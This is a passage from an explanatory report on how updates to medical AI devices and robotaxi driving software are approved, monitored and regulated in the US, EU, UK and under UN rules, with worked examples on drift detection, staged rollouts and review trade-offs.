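The plan allowed sensitivity and specificity to fall by up to ten percentage points, and the new version passed comfortably. The totals in the table and the two versions' agreement on 290 patients show that the update corrected eight errors and introduced two. Chance could explain the overall improvement.

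A ten-point margin is generous for a model with a sensitivity of 41%, because a drop of ten points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the first version finds. The scans came from patients who joined registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so the test provides little evidence of how either version performs on the newest scanners.

### Few devices have a plan

Only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). Eglovitch (2026) reported the figures in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

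Other counts are inconsistent with Dabek and colleagues' count. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that in 2025 alone, the FDA cleared 22 radiology devices with plans. Together, that is 50 devices, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the studies must have counted differently. The FDA's records may be partly responsible. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, its public database and the device's summary did not match. Even on the highest count, five out of six new devices had no plan.

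Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee. A maker that expects its next version to use a different design or serve a new purpose would have to apply again anyway.

The public descriptions of the plans are often incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the plans. Among devices with a notification plan, the methods included changes to the label or instructions for 70%, messages in the software for 33% and direct contact with users for 30%. A radiologist who has learned where the old version tends to go wrong may not reread the instructions after an update.

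None of the public summaries in the radiology review described continuous monitoring or how much drift would lead the maker to retrain. The full plans may contain this information, but a hospital choosing between two products can't use it to compare them.

### What US rules require after sale

The adverse-event reports that US makers must file rarely reveal a gradual decline in performance. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA suggests that makers also explain how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events, and say whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. It also asks whether they have a plan to monitor performance in use and, if not, why they don't need one. A maker can therefore argue that it doesn't need to monitor, and these questions apply only to devices with a change plan.

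*Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) quotes FDA leaders as saying that the need to monitor AI where it is used was "becoming increasingly evident". In 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the guidance covers plans for detecting data drift after a device is sold.

In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comments, due that December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request doesn't oblige anyone to monitor these devices, and it is unclear whether the FDA has the powers it would need. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that Congress has ordered the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal authority to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. Some companies and experts want the FDA to have new powers, while others think the existing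 ones are enough.

### European and British rules

In the EU, an update can require a new conformity assessment (the check a device must pass before sale) under either of two laws. The Medical Device Regulation uses the term "significant change", and the AI Act uses "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the two concepts don't correspond directly, so a maker may have to analyse the same update twice.

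The AI Act makes an exception for changes that the maker defined in advance and documented at the first assessment, but it doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be. The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent yet. A proposed reform would add change control plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate the changes they will need.

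The EU AI Act will probably classify most medical AI as high-risk, which brings duties for hospitals as well as makers. The Act came into force in August 2024, and Rotalinti and colleagues say its requirements phase in through August 2027. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for products such as medical devices until August 2028 at the latest.

In Great Britain, stricter rules on how makers monitor their devices after sale took effect in June 2025. Rotalinti and colleagues say that new guidance gives makers the main responsibility for detecting and managing drift. Regulators usually use audits and surveillance rules to check that the maker has a suitable process, rather than monitoring the models directly.

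British data protection law may also apply. The Information Commissioner's Office says organisations must keep an AI system statistically accurate after deployment, and that drift can make its use of personal data unfair. Using a model that gets worse for only one ethnic group could therefore break the law, even if the model's average accuracy hardly changes.

Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that makers set two drift thresholds in advance, one for a warning and one for action. A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic tool might justify suspending it, while a small, slow drift might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. They leave the values to the maker, because the acceptable loss of performance depends on what the tool does.

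### What happens in practice

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public approval documents of 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. It found that 9.0% of the documents, or about 62, contained a prospective study for surveillance after sale. Papers on medical AI often cite this figure as the share of FDA-listed AI tools that have a plan for monitoring after deployment.

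The 9% figure covers only studies mentioned in approval documents, which makes it narrower than the usual claim. A maker might monitor its device without mentioning a study in those documents, or describe a study and never finish it, so the figure doesn't measure how many makers have a monitoring plan or carry one out. The same review found that only 46.1% of the documents gave detailed results from performance tests, which may matter more to a hospital. Without those results, a hospital has no published baseline to compare its own figures with.

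There is also little published evidence on which monitoring methods work in hospitals. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) screened more than 13,000 publications up to November 2023 and found 39 that described a specific method for monitoring clinical AI. Of these, a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported trying or using the method in care that could affect patients.

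Most of the 39 publications that Andersen and colleagues reviewed recommended familiar measures such as sensitivity and AUC, usually without explanation. These measures require prompt, reliable diagnoses. The one official guideline they found gave little advice on methods and seemed to assume that hospitals would have these diagnoses. Only three of the publications dealt with monitoring whether a model treats groups of patients fairly. Andersen and colleagues concluded that hospitals have to work out their own approaches, which may differ widely.

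More hospitals may monitor their AI models than publish reports about it, and some large organisations monitor theirs well. Clalit traced a shift in its hospital-admission model to a new laboratory kit, and staff at the Mayo Clinic noticed when a brain-scan model stopped running. Both organisations have far more technical staff than a typical small hospital.

### Who should monitor, and who should pay

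Makers and hospitals each have information that the other lacks. A maker knows when it has changed the model and can compare results from many customers, while a hospital knows when it has replaced a scanner and has the patients' diagnoses. For example, Kheiron could choose new thresholds for Mia in Scotland only because researchers gave it data from the clinic.

Makers and hospitals also have different incentives to look for faults. A maker that looks hard may find a reason to recall its own product. A hospital has more reason to look, since its patients bear the harm, but it may have too few patients to detect a fault. The mammography service in the earlier example needed 69 cancers, or nine weeks of screening, to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A hospital that sees one cancer a week would need about 16 months.

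If ten such hospitals sent their results to a shared registry, they could detect the same fall in seven weeks if it affected all of them, as a fault in a new release might. But if only one hospital had changed its scanner, overall sensitivity across the registry would fall from 90% to 89%, which would be very hard to notice. Registries would therefore have to record each hospital's scanner and software versions and analyse them separately, and small hospitals would still need simple local checks, such as a chart of the call-back rate.

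Hospitals also need staff for monitoring. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Geneva University Hospitals develops, tests and monitors its own tools for reading tissue slides. It lists ten roles, including a deployment engineer, a laboratory manager and a quality officer, although one person can fill several. The hospital can spread the cost over more than 230,000 slides a year. A hospital that buys a finished product needs fewer of these people, but Janowczyk and colleagues say that even an approved diagnostic test needs a local check before use.

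One of the Geneva tools checks about 100 slides a week for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. It cut the average review time from 36.2 to 26.7 seconds per case. If each case is one slide, the tool saves about 16 minutes a week, or 14 hours a year. Monitoring it for more than 14 staff hours a year would take up more time than the tool saves. The monitoring could still be worthwhile, since pathologists also reported more confidence in their decisions, but a hospital that bought the tool only to save time would have a weak case for monitoring it properly.

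According to 24x7 Magazine, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to let makers of medical AI submit detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, and suggested that this could also simplify clearance. The association opposes a separate set of rules for evaluating AI after sale.

Making manufacturers responsible for monitoring could help small hospitals, even though manufacturers would probably pass on the cost. Suppose monitoring a model costs each hospital $50,000 a year, regardless of size. A hospital that does 50,000 scans a year would pay $1 per scan, and one that does 2,500 would pay $20. If the manufacturer monitored the model centrally and charged every customer the same amount per scan, the small hospital would pay much less. The manufacturer would then be checking its own product, so someone independent would need access to the results.

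## How self-driving software releases are approved and monitored

A US maker of medical AI generally needs the FDA's approval for a significant change. A US robotaxi company decides for itself when new driving software is ready, and federal regulators usually act only if something goes wrong. Europe requires approval in advance and the UK is introducing a similar requirement, though not every update needs approval.

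### From code to fleet

Waymo has published a fairly detailed account of how it approves a release. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company makes a fresh decision for each new software version, vehicle type or expansion into new driving conditions. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the process as Waymo staff now carry it out. A candidate release goes through roughly these steps:

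1. Simulated emergencies. Engineers run the new software through scenarios in which another road user creates a danger, and count the collisions and serious injuries. They compare the results with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road.
2. Replay of past driving. They take crashes and near misses from earlier driving and simulate what could have happened with the new software. Together with real crashes, this gives a predicted crash rate, which they compare with human drivers and with earlier releases.
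3. Real driving on closed courses and public roads. This also helps to check the simulator. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes running the same software in simulation and on a test track, which Waymo does each time it starts fully autonomous operations in new conditions.
4. Review. Specialists report on twelve criteria, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides.
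5. Staged rollout. The release goes to the fleet in phases. The board can also cap the total mileage, divide it between cities, or leave out difficult conditions such as dense fog.
6. Monitoring. Staff check whether the cars perform as predicted and can suspend all or part of the service. They also collect safety concerns from employees, riders and the public, according to Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework* (2020).

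Besides crashes, the twelve criteria include cybersecurity, obeying traffic rules, blocking other traffic, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. No single criterion takes priority, and the board weighs them together by judgement, because Waymo has no way to combine such different risks into one number. If a release is predicted to crash less but break traffic rules slightly more often, the published process doesn't determine whether it passes.

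Waymo also uses data from earlier releases if it considers that data still relevant, and how much it relies on the data depends on how much has changed. The conservative Bayesian methods are meant to quantify this same judgement.

A staged rollout limits the damage from common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and 5% of its cars get the new release in the first week. A fault that causes an incident every 20,000 miles would cause about ten incidents that week, instead of 200 with a full rollout, and engineers would probably notice. A fault that causes an incident every million miles would have only an 18% chance of appearing that week. Waymo's school-bus fault led to citations about once every million miles.

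When monitoring reveals a fault, the company can go back to the old version, as Tesla did in 2021. This is quick, but it brings back any faults the new release had fixed. A hotfix avoids that problem but takes time to write and test. The company can also restrict where its cars drive until it has a fix, as Waymo did after its cars entered freeway construction zones.

### What companies disclose

Waymo publishes its criteria for approving releases but not the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues leave these out, arguing that companies and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use, though they cite other papers on how Waymo sets some targets. They also say that a single event has been enough to block a release or restrict one already in use, but they don't say how often this has happened. Outsiders can't see a given release's test results, the size of each rollout stage, or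 the share of candidate releases that the board rejects.

Waymo's Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The company sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them for a release that is about to fail. A separate internal team tests the reasoning behind the process, but everyone involved in the decision works for Waymo, which wants to launch.

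Outside audits are of limited help. CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited its safety case programme and found that it met industry guidance and an international standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses that argument, so it is evidence that the process is orderly, but not that any particular release is safe.

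### The American approach

In the United States, vehicle makers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated driving system drives, so NHTSA oversees driving behaviour mainly through its power to investigate defects and order recalls. Its follow-up of companies' crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

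NHTSA began work on performance standards for automated driving systems in March 2026. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that officials want to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). They plan to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. In September, the agency was still preparing an early notice to ask for comments (Fischer, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, 2026).

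The timetable for the standards looks ambitious. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them. The consortium started no earlier than July 2026, so it could still be working six months after the standards are due. It is also unclear how a standard would apply to updates made after a vehicle is first sold, since federal vehicle standards mainly apply before then.

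Fischer expects new voluntary guidance to cover over-the-air software updates. Congress is considering bills on self-driving cars, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) called the path to a comprehensive federal framework uncertain.

The closest thing to advance federal approval is an exemption granted to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so it needed an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA (2026) granted one until July 2028, on the condition that Zoox follows "operational authorizations", which the agency can change as the technology develops. These let NHTSA influence how and where the cars operate, but the agency does not describe them as a check on each software release. Waymo's current cars have ordinary controls and don't need such an exemption.

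States can be stricter. California requires permits for testing and for commercial service. A company needs further approval to go beyond the conditions in its permit, but not for each routine release. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, companies must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy a light vehicle (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each stage.

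Driving 50,000 miles can reveal clumsy driving but provides little evidence about crash risk. At the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, a car would have an 83% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. A car with ten times that rate would still have a 15% chance.

Since July, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notices should help reveal faults that cause no crash. The state can also restrict a permit, and in November 2026 it banned Waymo's cars from freeways.

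### Approval in advance

UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, covers software updates for vehicles in general. It applies in countries that have adopted it under a 1958 treaty on vehicle approvals, which the United States has not joined. The EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024.

Under the regulation, an authority mostly approves the maker's process. It inspects how the maker plans, tests, records and delivers updates, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each release, the maker must check whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If so, the maker must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. Otherwise, the maker can release the update without asking. If installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or a safe state.

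The maker is therefore the first to judge which updates matter. This is easy if an update raises the car's top automated speed, but much harder if engineers have retrained a perception model. The car's official description may then stay the same while its behaviour changes in situations nobody tested.

Two new sets of UN rules deal with automated driving itself. They have different legal effects, although many reports, including UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), described them as adopted in June 2026. One, Regulation 185 under the 1958 treaty, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

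The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which the United States voted for. Countries that vote for such a regulation have to consider it under their own lawmaking procedures, but it binds carmakers only once a country puts it into national law. Regulation No. 26 requires a safety management system, testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

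Regulation 2022/1426 already set EU rules for fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it limited approvals to small series, or 1,500 of each type a year for passenger cars. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise self-driving vehicles and makes a named company responsible for how each one drives. The safety principles under the Act must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into use in the second half of 2027.

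| Rules | Updates that need new approval | Reporting once vehicles are in use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | None in general | Certain crashes, and safety defects | In force |
| California | Changes that go beyond the permit | Includes replies to police notices | In force, with new rules from 2026 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Those that affect approved features | No routine reports on driving performance | In force |
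| UN Regulation 185 | Those that affect the approved ADS | Safety events and results of monitoring | Not yet in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Those that affect the approved ADS | Serious safety events, and regular reports | In force |
| UK Act of 2024 | Left mostly to detailed rules | Information the regulator requires, which also has to monitor performance itself | Not fully in force |

None of these systems requires an authority to test every release. The main difference is that an authority in Europe can refuse an important update before it reaches the road, while NHTSA has to find a defect afterwards.

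### When a trained component changes

Two documents describe what a safety case should contain for a vehicle that uses machine learning. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI in road vehicles, followed in 2024. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

UL 4600 requires a company to keep its safety case up to date throughout the vehicle's life. When something changes, including a trained model, the company must work out which parts of the safety case are affected and renew the evidence for them. The standard also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles.

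ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained component in more detail. It asks developers to set safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep checking after deployment that the safety argument still holds. If they retrain the model on new data, they need to consider whether the data have new gaps as well as whether the test score has improved.

For example, a company might retrain its pedestrian detector. The old version detected pedestrians at least 50 metres away in rain, and the company used that distance when it tested the car's braking. The new version misses fewer pedestrians overall, but in rain it sometimes doesn't detect them until they are 45 metres away. At 30 mph, this gives the car about 0.4 seconds less to react. The earlier braking tests therefore no longer apply, even though the brakes haven't changed.

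A good safety case would show this connection, but only if someone wrote down the 50-metre assumption, and a large system has many such assumptions. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in a similar way, from a new prediction method and an older feature that relied on its output.

### Whether updates should be faster or slower

Fast updates can remove a fault from a whole fleet in days. Waymo finished installing its school-bus hotfix 18 days after deciding on it. Ordinary recalls require owners to take their cars to a dealer, and many never do. NHTSA also argues that fixed exemption conditions suit an automated driving system poorly because its abilities and operating area keep changing.

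But fast releases can spread a new fault as widely as a fix, and a quick fix may be incomplete, as Waymo's school-bus hotfix probably was. Advocates of advance approval argue that an outside reviewer, with no launch date to meet, might catch such problems before release.

Review prevents more incidents than it causes if

chance of a new fault × share of faults that reviewers catch × incidents the fault would cause > weekly incidents from the known fault × weeks of delay

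Suppose a known fault causes two incidents a week and approval of the fix takes eight weeks, so 16 incidents occur during the delay. Suppose also that one fix in 20 introduces a new fault, which would cause 60 incidents before the company corrected it, and that reviewers catch half of these faults. Review then prevents an average of 1.5 incidents per fix, so it would do far more harm than good. But if the release only adds a feature, such as driving in a new city, waiting leaves no known fault on the road, and the same review is worthwhile.

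These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real values. The share of faults that reviewers would catch is especially uncertain. Waymo's tests missed the school-bus fault even though the company had the recordings, the simulator and a criterion for obeying traffic rules. A government reviewer with less data might easily have missed it too. But a stopped school bus is a foreseeable hazard, so a regulator could require every release to pass a standard set of school-bus tests, including what the car does after it stops.

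Advocates of review also reply that once a fault is known, the company can stop driving in the affected conditions while reviewers check the fix. This works less well if the fault could appear anywhere, or if the company disagrees about the danger, as Waymo did in Austin.

Suspending a service may itself make roads less safe. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do, so if people drove all of the fleet's 4 million weekly miles instead, there would be about 12 more injury crashes a week. That estimate is probably too high, because some passengers would walk, take a bus or stay at home, and the comparison is Waymo's own. The estimate also doesn't justify keeping cars with a particular fault on the road if the company can avoid the fault by closing one route or stopping service for a few hours a day.

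A regulator could require approval for new abilities but allow urgent fixes to be released immediately and reviewed afterwards. Companies would then have to keep urgent fixes separate from new abilities. Waymo's school-bus hotfix came with other changes, so even an urgent release can contain changes that would otherwise need review before release.
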